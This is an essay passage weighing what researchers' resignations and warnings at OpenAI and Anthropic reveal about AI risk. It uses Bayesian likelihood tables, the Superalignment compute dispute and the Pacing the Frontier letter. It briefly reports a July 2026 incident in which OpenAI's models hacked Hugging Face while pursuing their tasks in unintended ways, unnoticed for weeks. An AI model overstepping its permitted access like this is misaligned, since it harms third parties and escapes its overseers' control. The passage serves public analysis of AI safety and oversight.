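Forlini counted the lost shares in Coxon's favour, since they protected him from the charge that he stood to make millions while telling others to stop. That addresses suspicions about his motives, but not the complaint from Krietzberg and Lorenz that he had told them too little. They could make the same complaint about someone who had given up ten times as much.

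### Whether insiders judge well

Lambert's objection is about how people at the companies form their opinions. He wrote that many employees, especially at Anthropic, are "out of touch", and that he and his friends outside the two companies commonly agree that people there work with "a religious energy". He doesn't blame them as individuals, because he thinks anyone living in that environment would end up with a distorted view of technical progress.

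If so, the listener with a friend at an AI company should expect more false alarms, which would move her towards the top row of the table. But the evidence is thin, consisting mostly of Lambert's own encounters and the impressions of his friends, who may have a shared outlook of their own. Lambert also has something to lose from public alarm. He supports open models, which anyone can download and run, and he expects governments to restrict them severely if somebody uses one in an attack.

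Coxon's own account gives Lambert some support. He told Axios that it sometimes feels like "there's maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, and that this can help justify pushing ahead. Such paranoia is also a distortion, but it makes people race, so an insular company could be wrong about its rivals and still be right about AI.

Lambert also concedes that many of the insiders were among the earliest people to bet on AI, and that they "have been right again and again" in forecasting what it could do, better than he could have done himself. But he thinks their next forecast, that AI that does AI research will make progress explode, may still be wrong. He expects real but much smaller gains, because people will still have to build the models and decide how to divide up resources, and because AI has weaknesses that extra research effort won't fix. He calls this "lossy self-improvement".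 He considers the chance of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing, but thinks AI-caused disasters, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, are worth debating.

Coxon's forecast depends on two claims: that AI will continue to improve very quickly, and that very capable AI will escape control and kill people. Insiders have earned some trust on the first, so their record should count for more there than Lambert allows. But a record of predicting what AI can do is much weaker evidence about the second. For example, correctly predicting in 2015 that computers would soon write good software shows nothing about whether they will obey us.

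Outsiders can now examine some of the evidence about whether AI can be controlled, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026. Lambert believes the models were persistently trying to finish their assigned tasks in ways nobody had intended. He also wrote that the companies are not watching their models closely enough, and that in some cases OpenAI did not know about the hacks for weeks. A reader replied that the attack showed a substantial risk of losing control of AI even before it can improve itself. The reader found little comfort in the models "doing what we told them to do", because somebody will eventually give an AI system careless or malicious instructions. Both could read about the attack, and neither had to consider what anyone had given up by resigning.

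### What happened to Jan Leike's charge

Leike made a complaint that outsiders could partly check. When he left OpenAI in May 2024, he said that safety had lost out to "shiny products", a judgement about a whole company. But he also said that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and was sometimes "struggling for compute", the computing power that AI research needs. As the team's co-lead, he was in a position to know.

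OpenAI created the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, the company committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years.

Four days after Leike resigned, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work agreed it had never received anything close to 20%. Its share came out of a budget that OpenAI reviewed every quarter, and OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests for more between reviews. The team did publish one notable paper, on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but a source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. By then it had disbanded the team and was reassigning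 the 25 or so remaining members.

Kahn's sources were anonymous and probably knew one another. Researchers nearly always want more computing power than they get, so members of the team would have had a grievance in any case. But they said they feared for their jobs or their equity, so talking to a journalist was a risk, and they gave checkable details, such as the name of the executive who relayed the refusals. Five supported Leike's account and said the shortage got worse after the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, while the sixth said the team had been short from the start. This disagreement makes it less likely that they had rehearsed a story together. If the sixth source is right, safety did not lose priority to products over those months, because Superalignment had never had the priority that OpenAI promised.

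OpenAI defended itself later that summer, after several senators asked in a *Letter to OpenAI*, published by Senator Schatz's office, whether it would honour the 20 percent promise. The company replied that it was doing so, but that the promise had always covered safety work across the company, not one team. Altman wrote much the same on X, according to NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers*. This is half right. The original announcement did say that OpenAI expected "many teams to contribute", but it promised the computing power for aligning superintelligence, which is a far narrower category than "safety". Work to stop ChatGPT from giving dangerous medical advice would count as safety, but it would do little to solve the problem OpenAI described in 2023.

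The promise was also easier to keep than it sounded. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and had promised the problem 20 of them by July 2027. One of Kahn's sources pointed out that nobody had said how OpenAI would spread them over the four years. It could supply 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and the rest in the last. If its total had grown to 1,000 units by then, the 20 units would be only 2 percent of the total. So Leike's team could have been severely short of computing power in 2024 even if OpenAI was keeping its promise.

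The shortage alone doesn't prove the broader charge. In their reply to Leike, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, put much more emphasis on testing the models OpenAI was building than on theories about how to control future ones. Leaders who sincerely thought testing was the better route to safety might also have refused Superalignment's requests. But there is some evidence that products were taking resources from research in general. TechBriefly's *OpenAI loses safety and economics leads to rivals amid ChatGPT pivot* (2026), drawing on *Financial Times* reporting, described the company denying or cutting funding for projects outside its main language models. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told the newspaper that the company remained committed to long-term research. If both reports are right, Leike's team may have suffered mainly because its work was far from the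 product, rather than because of its subject.

Since then OpenAI has reorganised its safety work repeatedly. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) listed the changes:

- In October 2024 the AGI Readiness team ended when Brundage, its leader, resigned.
- In February 2026 OpenAI closed the Mission Alignment team, Superalignment's successor, after 16 months.
- In July 2026 it placed its safety teams under the same executive as research, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left.

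Chen said the July change would let safety staff influence models and launches earlier. Critics answered that a safety team reporting to the head of research finds it harder to delay a launch. Both could be true, and fast-growing companies often reorganise, so the list of changes is only moderate evidence for Leike's warning.

One often-cited claim is in dispute. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) repeated a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this the next day, and Constantin acknowledged that she should have asked the company for comment before publishing. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate risks, such as biological weapons and hacking, but they disagree about whether that amounts to disbanding the team. OpenAI added that these staff all report to its head of safety.

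The most specific support for Leike came in May 2026, when the court in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI heard a sworn deposition from Mira Murati, the company's former chief technology officer. Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, reported her testimony that Altman had once told her, wrongly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. Asked whether she thought he had been telling the truth, she said no. Murati now runs a competing AI company, but lying in a deposition is a crime. Her account is also awkward for her, because Kahn's sources had named her as one of the executives involved in refusing Leike's team more computing power.

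Another former employee, Rosie Campbell, testified that building superintelligence without proper safety measures would go against OpenAI's mission. According to NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny*, OpenAI's lawyers pressed her to admit that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach was still better than that of Musk's own company, xAI. Even if that is true, it doesn't answer Leike's criticism, which compared OpenAI's safety work with its product work, not with xAI's safety work.

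KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reported that a federal jury sided with OpenAI. Musk had accused the company of betraying its non-profit origins, so the verdict does not settle whether OpenAI neglected safety.

The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 should make people somewhat more confident in Leike's charge, though by less than the reporting on his team's computing power or Murati's testimony did. Nolan (2026) reported that some AI safety experts thought the models involved might have crossed a line in OpenAI's own rules for controlling risk. Such an incident is more likely at a company that neglects safety, but it could also happen at a careful one, since OpenAI was running models of unprecedented ability, and Leike's team had been preparing for systems much more capable than these.

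Leike was probably right about the computing power, and the wider charge has held up fairly well, although some of the evidence comes from OpenAI's competitors and from people it had disappointed. The confirmation came from other people who had seen the same things and from a witness under oath, and almost none of it depended on what he gave up by resigning. OpenAI could settle whether he was right about the computing power by publishing how much it has given to superintelligence alignment since July 2023. The four-year period for keeping its promise ends in July 2027.

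## Warnings from people who stay

In July 2026, roughly 1,200 people at AI companies signed a warning and stayed in their jobs, about a hundred for each of the dozen best-known people who left. Much of what people who stay say carries little risk for them, but some of their warnings are riskier to make than others.

### From safe to risky

One of the most famous warnings about AI carried little risk for the company leaders who signed it. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed it. Altman and Amodei had no boss who might object, and the statement did not commit anyone to act.

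The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) was about as safe to sign. The signers warned that AI companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing, or "pacing", this kind of progress, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signers, as saying that "they don't want a pause".

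Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So an OpenAI researcher who signed was publicly agreeing with her bosses.

When the letter had 1,171 signers, 76 had added personal comments, and some went beyond the agreed text. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in a "deadly race" towards an intelligence explosion, in which AI's ability to create better AI would reach a critical point, like a runaway nuclear chain reaction. He added, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." His language was much stronger than the letter's, but he blamed the race rather than OpenAI, so the risk to him was probably still small.

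Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, came closer to criticising his own company. In a blog post two days before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). That includes OpenAI, which had begun training a much more powerful model nine days earlier, but it also includes every rival, and Pachocki is one of the people who run OpenAI.

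### Hubinger and Marks

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, criticised his employer by name. Within a day of Coxon's post, he replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He said his own estimate of the chance of this was more than 10 percent within the next decade. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to get one. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) noted that he considered current models low-risk, so he was warning about systems that nobody has built yet.

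Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, posted a longer explanation in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said they carry on because of commercial incentives and because they think they are racing less responsible developers. Researchers have methods that can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour, but none that can reliably align them. The plan, as far as there is one, is to make AI good enough at alignment research to align its successors better than people could. He added that many staff "desperately want to slow down", and that this was the point of the July letter, which he had signed.

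Only Hubinger and Marks were putting their jobs at any risk by backing Coxon. Press accounts often count Joe Benton as a third Anthropic researcher who did so, but he had already left the company when he called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", as Lichtenberg quoted him.

They could also have lost money. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and a post that scared off investors would have hurt everyone who held equity. Anthropic reacted mildly. A spokesperson said that it had "always been transparent" about AI's benefits and risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Hubinger and Marks could probably have expected this, since Amodei had told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". If the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired a month later are right about why they were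 fired, employees elsewhere can't count on the same tolerance.

### Statements against interest

A person's words can be good evidence of what she believes even if she lost nothing by saying them, provided she had a reason to keep quiet. American courts normally exclude hearsay, but the Federal Rules of Evidence make an exception for some statements that were so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made them only if she believed them. Likewise, a customer learns almost nothing from a used-car dealer's claim that his cars are reliable, but a dealer who admits that the brakes are worn is probably telling the truth.

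Many people think that talk of extinction is closer to a sales pitch. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* summarised the critics' case, which is that Anthropic and OpenAI are hyping their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour the leading companies. A warning that a machine could end the world can also advertise how powerful it is. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people took Hubinger's post for either a public-relations disaster or "fear marketing". If the critics are right, the companies would issue such warnings whether or not they believed them, and listeners should ignore them.

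The two readings are easier to compare if each warning is split into the parts that would help sell AI and the parts that wouldn't.

| Who warned | What a salesman would happily say | What a salesman would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, May 2023 | AI may be powerful enough to threaten humanity | Nothing |
| Signers of *Pacing the Frontier* | AI companies may be close to automating AI research | Progress could escape control, and no company wants to slow down alone |
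| Pachocki | More powerful AI will help to make later AI safe | No lab can responsibly keep up this pace for much longer |
| Marks | Developers are racing against less responsible rivals | They also carry on for commercial reasons, and cannot reliably align what they build |
| Hubinger | Anthropic is trying its best | Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence |

The advertising theory explains the 2023 statement quite well. Two weeks before he signed it, Altman urged the US Senate to require licences for the most powerful AI models, a rule that OpenAI could have met more easily than a start-up could. He may well have been sincere, but a blog post he wrote in early 2015, before OpenAI existed, is better evidence of that than his signature. In it, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

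Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, makes a similar point about the whole field. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has been publishing papers on the danger since at least 2008, when there were no AI company valuations for such warnings to raise. Goedecke is a useful witness because he doesn't share the belief. He admits he is conflicted but ultimately finds the extinction scenarios too silly to believe.

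The theory that these warnings are marketing is much less convincing in Hubinger's case. Someone promoting Anthropic would say that AI is dangerous and that Anthropic knows how to make it safe, but Hubinger, whose job is to make it safe, said that Anthropic did not know how. Axios compared this to Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe and that Boeing still didn't know how to prevent it.

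Anthropic's frankness may be partly marketing, if only a little, since the company may want people to think of it as the honest AI company. But if someone counts boasts, denials and confessions all as marketing, no statement could be evidence against their theory.

Azeem Azhar, who invests in AI, wrote in a post quoted by SiliconANGLE that if Anthropic was intellectually honest, the risk "better appear on their S-1", the prospectus that a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. In October 2026, Anthropic did warn investors in its S-1 that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also acknowledged that people inside the company shared this concern, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

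This test was too easy to pass, though. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, pointed out that every company has to list its risks when it goes public. Investors can sue if a company leaves out a serious risk, so careful lawyers might have listed extinction even if nobody at Anthropic believed in it. Anthropic's list ran to about 70,000 words, against fewer than 16,000 in Meta's.

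Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the company's prospectus covered existential risk only briefly and played the danger down "quite a lot" in order to sound like a normal business. A company that believed fear sold shares would have emphasized the danger in its prospectus, so Anthropic apparently believed that fear would put investors off. This suggests that Hubinger's post in September went against his employer's interest and, assuming that he holds Anthropic shares, against his own.

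### The charge that staying contradicts the warning

The computer scientist Cal Newport took Hubinger and Marks at their word and was appalled. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he wrote that they were building what they believed to be a weapon of mass destruction and had declared that they had "no interest in stopping". That is unfair to Marks, who had said that many of his colleagues were desperate to slow down. But Newport's underlying question is reasonable. Why would anyone work for a company that, by their own estimate, might help to kill everybody?

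Marks answers that he hopes his safety research will make extinction less likely. The stakes are so high that even a tiny effect would justify the work. A researcher who cut the risk from 10 percent to 9.9999 percent would save 8,000 lives on average, more than most doctors can hope to save. But if her research mainly helps the company release stronger models sooner, and so raises the risk by the same amount, it would cause 8,000 deaths on average. She may find it hard to tell which she is doing, and her salary depends on the answer.

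Others stay because they need access. An Anthropic safety researcher argued in *The Checklist* that the company's ability to do safety work depends largely on having frontier technology. This is true of some research, since a university can't run experiments on a model that a company hasn't released. But the researcher also concluded that staying close to the frontier was perhaps the company's top priority for the time being, subject to safety constraints. A company that didn't care about safety would also prioritize staying close to the frontier, but without those constraints.

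The most common defence is that somebody worse would do the work instead. Companies can use the same argument to justify racing. As Goedecke explains, some researchers believe that the first superintelligent AI will be able to stop everyone else from building another, so anyone who thinks they can build a safe one ought to hurry. Every company can reason this way at once, which leads to the race that Coxon complained about.

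The strength of this defence for an individual depends on their job. If Hubinger resigned, Anthropic might replace him with someone less worried, and its safety work might suffer. The defence is weaker for someone in Coxon's position, because a replacement who didn't worry about extinction would probably do pretraining in much the same way.

An alarmed person could sincerely give any of these reasons, but someone who mainly liked the pay could give them too. A better test is whether people who say they stay for the influence use it even when that is awkward. Hubinger did when he told the public that his company had no plan.

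### Five signatures or one resignation

The July letter had more than a thousand signatures, and many pieces of weak evidence can add up to strong evidence. In the example of the listener who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI is gravely dangerous, a researcher was 1.13 times as likely to sign a mild statement if the danger was grave as if it wasn't, and about 1.85 times as likely to resign with a warning.

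If she picks five researchers at random, finds that all five have signed, and knows that they decided separately, she can raise 1.13 to the fifth power, which gives about 1.85. Five independent signatures are therefore as strong evidence as one resignation, and either would raise her estimate to 32 percent. Twenty independent signatures would raise it to 74 percent. But if one of the twenty signers thought hard about it and the other nineteen copied him, their signatures are only as strong evidence as one, and her estimate should be 22 percent.

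Real signers fall somewhere in between. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatures on the day it came out. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 on 2 August, so about 190 people signed after they could see that their companies' chief scientists already had. The first 1,134 may also have known who else was signing, since somebody had to collect the names beforehand.

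Lichtenberg described what economists call an information cascade. Once enough people have visibly endorsed a view, a newcomer can rationally ignore her own judgement and copy them, because so many people seem unlikely to be wrong. But each of them may have copied the people before them for the same reason.

Having some people sign because others had was close to the purpose of the letter. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. People who want to slow down together need to see one another's names to know that the others want it too. This makes the letter more useful for organising a slowdown, but when people sign because others have, an outsider learns less from the number of signatures about whether AI is dangerous.

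People can also agree because they share a background, without copying each other. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, told Nolan that the letter was striking because it united companies with "many bitter rivalries and disagreements". A hundred signatures from four companies are indeed better evidence than the same number from one. But these companies are less independent than they look, because Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, as did Jan Leike, who signed as an Anthropic employee.

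Hubinger's profile on the Effective Altruism Forum lists OpenAI as a former employer too, along with MIRI, a research institute that was warning about superintelligence long before ChatGPT. This history makes it even less likely that he invented his fears to sell shares, but also less likely that he got them from anything he saw at Anthropic. His alarm is therefore weaker evidence about AI than that of someone who joined as a sceptic.

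The signature count is also hard to interpret because nobody has published how many people saw the letter and declined. In the example, 78 percent of researchers sign if the danger is grave and 69 percent if it isn't. To collect 1,324 signatures, the organisers would have had to ask about 1,700 people if the danger is grave, or about 1,920 if it isn't. An outsider who doesn't know how many they asked can't tell which is the case.

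Even if a thousand people had signed the letter independently, they would have endorsed only what it said. A researcher who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could sign it in good conscience, because having the means to slow down seems prudent at that level of risk too. Hubinger's few sentences are worth more than a great many signatures as a report of what one well-placed insider thinks, because they included a probability, a time limit and an admission about his own company's work.

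Marks's remark that senior staff worry most is also informative if true, but it is harder to confirm. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic and taking technical philosophy more seriously* guessed the reverse about Anthropic, that its alignment researchers saw more risk of misaligned AI than Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan did. Marks has the advantage of working there. Both could be right, since Amodei may worry more than his staff about other dangers, such as dictators using AI.

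### What only a resignation can show

Hubinger told the public more about the state of alignment research at Anthropic than Coxon did, and if he stays, journalists can ask him again next year. But outsiders cannot see what he lost by posting. He may have lost influence in meetings, the company's permission to give interviews, or nothing. The same problem applies to other things an alarmed employee could do without leaving, such as refusing to work on stronger models, arguing against a launch or giving away her salary. Any of these could be a bigger sacrifice than resigning, but outsiders would usually have to take her word for it, and she might easily persuade herself that she was doing enough.

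Anyone can check whether Coxon still works at Anthropic, and if he had lied about leaving, the company would have had a strong reason to say so.

A resignation also ends the speaker's pay, which changes how people can interpret what she says afterwards. Someone who stays is still being paid by the company when she says that things have improved. Hubinger acknowledged this after writing on the forum that he thought Anthropic was very good, adding, "but I work at Anthropic, so take that as you will". Coxon no longer needs that caveat when he talks about Anthropic, but he still needs a similar one for OpenAI because he owns shares in it.

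## Whether the people who resign are the most alarmed

Before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he discussed the decision with many of his colleagues. They stayed, though they broadly agreed with him that the industry's course carried significant risks, according to TIME's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*. If he was more frightened than they were, anyone who learns about AI companies mainly from him will overestimate how frightened the staff are. This would be a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the people heard from are not typical of their group.

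### The average leaver and the average colleague

A hypothetical company shows how large this effect could be. Its 100 employees disagree about the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, and the more worried ones are more likely to resign with a warning in any given year.

| Estimated chance of catastrophe | Staff | Chance of resigning with a warning | Expected leavers per year |
|---|---|---|---|
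| 2% | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 30 | 1% | 0.3 |
| 30% | 15 | 5% | 0.75 |
| 70% | 5 | 20% | 1 |

The average estimate among the staff is 12 percent. About two people a year leave with a warning, and their average is (0.3 × 10 + 0.75 × 30 + 1 × 70) ÷ 2.05, or about 47 percent. An outsider who heard only from them would think the staff's average estimate was roughly four times as high as it is.

The gap in this example arises without anyone exaggerating. People who aren't worried don't give up their pay to warn about AI, so audiences can trust that someone who does is worried. For the same reason, they can't treat her as a typical employee.

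How much a leaver's 70 percent estimate should change an outsider's mind depends on why it differs so much from her colleagues' estimates. If all 100 people have seen the same test results, the five most worried probably differ from the rest in temperament or in what they believed before they joined. If those five run the tests and the others have only heard about them, their estimate deserves more weight than the average. Readers can seldom tell from a farewell post which is the case.

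### One resignation or five

Even if AI posed little danger, a company with thousands of staff would probably employ a few people who thought otherwise, and sooner or later one of them would resign. A single resignation is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and the number of resignations is more useful.

Suppose a company has 2,000 staff. On average, two a year resign with a warning if the danger is grave, because what they see at work frightens more of them, and one a year does if it isn't. If people decide independently, the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for rare events, gives the chance of any particular number of these resignations in a year. The likelihood ratio for *k* resignations is 2ᵏ ÷ e, where e is about 2.718. The last column applies this ratio to the listener from the earlier examples, who starts by thinking there is a 20 percent chance that AI is gravely dangerous.

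| Warning resignations in a year | Chance if the danger is grave | Chance if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Listener's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 37% | 0.37 | 8% |
| 1 | 27% | 37% | 0.74 | 16% |
| 2 | 27% | 18% | 1.5 | 27% |
| 3 | 18% | 6% | 2.9 | 42% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 0.3% | 12 | 75% |

If she learns that exactly one person resigned all year, she should become slightly *less* worried, because she would have expected two if the danger were grave. In the earlier example, a friend's resignation raised her estimate from 20 to 32 percent because she had chosen that friend before he resigned, and any one person is very unlikely to resign. Here she hears about whoever happened to resign out of 2,000 people, so she mostly learns how few did.

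A headline that a researcher has quit falls somewhere in between, since she learns from it that at least one person has resigned but not whether others have. The chance of at least one resignation is 86 percent if the danger is grave and 63 percent if it isn't, so the headline would raise her estimate from 20 to about 25 percent.

She also needs to know how many people work at the company. Three resignations from a staff of 2,000 have a likelihood ratio of 2.9. If the company has grown to 4,000 and the expected numbers of resignations have doubled too, the ratio falls to about 1.1, which is hardly evidence at all. Lichtenberg's list of earlier warnings is hard to interpret for the same reason. The companies have grown a great deal since 2023, and nobody knows how many alarmed people to expect among so many employees.

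The weakest assumption is that people decide independently. If every lone resignation would prompt four colleagues to follow, five resignations amount to one independent decision, and the likelihood ratio drops from 12 back to 0.74. Some people who resign hope others will follow. Coxon urged researchers at the companies to "take this moment to call for different conditions", which Fortune (2026) read as a call to follow his lead, though people can also call for different conditions without quitting. A departure can prompt others even without such a call. After Miles Brundage left OpenAI in 2024 and the company broke up his AGI Readiness team, at least one colleague left and cited both events as reasons.

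Coxon and Joe Benton apparently decided separately, so their resignations can count as two pieces of evidence. Later resignations are harder to count, because on 8 October 2026 the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio publicly asked safety-minded researchers to leave. His letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio 2026), addressed the people he had trained and those who had learned from his work. A former student who quits after reading it may be just as alarmed as Coxon, but her exit is partly evidence of Bengio's influence.

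### Frightened people who stay

In the invented company, the most frightened staff leave first, but Coxon's account suggests that this may be wrong. He told TIME that a kind of fatalism kept others from resigning. They had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was to "put their head down" and make their own work as safe as possible, even if they saw "a decent chance the whole thing just spirals out of control".

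Benton describes a reason for staying that is closer to duty. Many of his former colleagues at Anthropic, he wrote, "are terrified by the risks of the systems they are building". He says the safety researchers he knows at AI companies feel trapped between leaving their jobs to less conscientious people and taking part in enormous harm. Benton worked on the safety team, so his friends are probably more worried than Anthropic's staff in general. His account still shows that some very frightened people stay, though not how many.

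People outside the companies can also be very alarmed and still think researchers should stay. *Do you work at an AI lab?* was a forum post pleading with AI researchers to quit. One commenter, who put the chance that AI will kill everyone at more than 50 percent, advised them to stay, partly because there might one day be enough worried staff to persuade their bosses to pause.

If the people whose estimate is 70 percent think like this commenter, they may be no more likely to resign than people at 30 percent, or may not resign at all. The table shows how the average leaver's estimate shifts when only the 70 percent group's behaviour changes.

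| How the five most worried staff behave | Average estimate among leavers |
|---|---|
| 20% a year resign | 47% |
| 5% a year resign, like the people at 30% | 33% |
| All of them stay | 24% |

Even if fatalism kept the five most frightened people in the company at work, as in the bottom row, the average leaver would still be twice as worried as the average colleague, because the 50 least worried people never resign with a warning. The gap would disappear only if staff who thought AI was safe resigned to warn about it as often as everyone else did, which would be very strange. So it is fairly safe to assume that leavers are more alarmed than the typical employee, but much less safe to assume that they are the most alarmed.

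There is some evidence that real companies look like this. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) mentions a *Financial Times* report that some staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute had sought counselling or taken time off because they feared their work could cause serious harm. If Marks is right that senior staff at AI companies worry more than junior ones, Coxon, a 27-year-old in his fourth month at Anthropic, may have been less frightened than some of the colleagues who stayed. Senior staff have other ways to act on their fears, such as arguing in the meetings that decide what to build, and they have more to lose by giving that up.

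People who stay may also talk themselves into lower estimates of the risk. Bengio says that for years he played down the arguments of colleagues who thought the field was building something unsafe, and told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would find a fix in time. He calls this "motivated reasoning, believing what I needed to believe" so that he could keep doing work he loved. He was a university professor who held no shares in a frontier AI company, so the temptation is presumably greater for people who do.

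The 12 percent average in the invented company could therefore be too low. But someone who has given up a career over a belief has a strong reason to avoid finding out that it was wrong, so her estimate could rise in the months after she leaves. An estimate she wrote down before she thought of resigning would be better evidence than one she gives on television afterwards.

### Who gets hired, and who can afford to go

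AI company employees are a selected group before anyone resigns, because people who are certain that AI will kill everyone mostly don't apply to build it, and neither do people who think it will never amount to much. Different companies also attract different people. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that Anthropic has made responsible development a core part of its identity, which presumably appeals to people who are worried about AI. According to Forlini, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and many of its founding staff have been sympathetic to effective altruism, a philosophical movement that takes the danger very seriously. Amodei denies being an adherent, and the company says its employees hold a diverse range of views. Coxon, who has worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, told TIME that OpenAI had "many more people who are there either just for money" or who hadn't thought about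 the stakes.

Hiring alone can change how many warnings the public hears. Suppose a second invented company has built the same AI as the first but hired more worried people. Of its 100 staff, 20 are at 2 percent, 30 at 10 percent, 30 at 30 percent and 20 at 70 percent. If people at each level resign as often as before, nearly six a year will leave with a warning instead of two. A journalist comparing the two would naturally conclude that something was going badly wrong at the second company. The average estimate among its leavers is 57 percent, not much above the first company's 47, although the average among all its staff is 26 percent, more than double the first company's.

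Too few people have resigned over AI risk so far to test whether those who resign are the most alarmed. Of the five best-known people who left because of the risk of catastrophe, or to speak about it, two came from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and one from Google.

TIME pointed out that many of the most prominent people to leave had worked on safety, whereas Coxon had helped to make the models more capable. Safety teams attract people who are already worried, so an alarmed safety researcher may have been alarmed before taking the job. Coxon says that the world looked very different to him three years ago, that he regrets his work, and that no single breakthrough changed his mind. He had concluded that AI was speeding up and that nobody had it under control. His alarm is more likely than a safety researcher's to be a response to what he saw on the job, but he is one of thousands of people who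 do similar work.

Money, age and family also affect who can leave. If these are unrelated to how worried people are, they don't distort the estimates that leavers quote. Halving every chance of resigning in the first invented company would leave the average leaver's estimate at 47 percent. But it would halve the number of leavers, so outsiders should expect fewer warnings from a company whose staff find it harder to leave, even if those staff are just as worried.

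Someone with plenty of savings probably needs less alarm to resign, so a wealthy leaver's alarm is likely to be closer to her colleagues' average than that of a leaver who could barely afford to go. Dropping vesting cliffs should also bring leavers closer to the average, since it makes leaving cheaper for everyone.

### Leavers with other messages

Most people who leave AI companies aren't warning anyone. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the paper behind the design of today's language models, left Google DeepMind for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins, left it for Anthropic. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) described both moves as part of a war for talent. If ten people a year left the first invented company for ordinary reasons, in addition to the two who left with warnings, and those ten were as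 worried as the average employee, the average estimate among everyone who left would be about 18 percent.

Alberto, a blogger who writes about AI and culture, thinks the news distorts the picture in the opposite direction. He argues that reporters like stories about people who leave one company for another, so the public rarely hears about the many who leave the industry because they fear for the world. There may well be such people, since confidentiality and exhaustion would keep some of them quiet. But he names only Coxon, whose story attracted about 140 million views, so his claim that there are many is a guess.

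Some people who leave with a public message still don't fit the model. Brundage is often on lists of safety resignations because he wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. He added that OpenAI's leaders would probably not dispute this, and that being unready now is different from being on course to be unready when it matters. But he left for other reasons. He wanted to be free to publish and to be less biased, and he felt that he had already told OpenAI's executives most of what he had to say. Asked whether people should work at OpenAI, he said that in most cases they should, which is close to the opposite of Bengio's advice.

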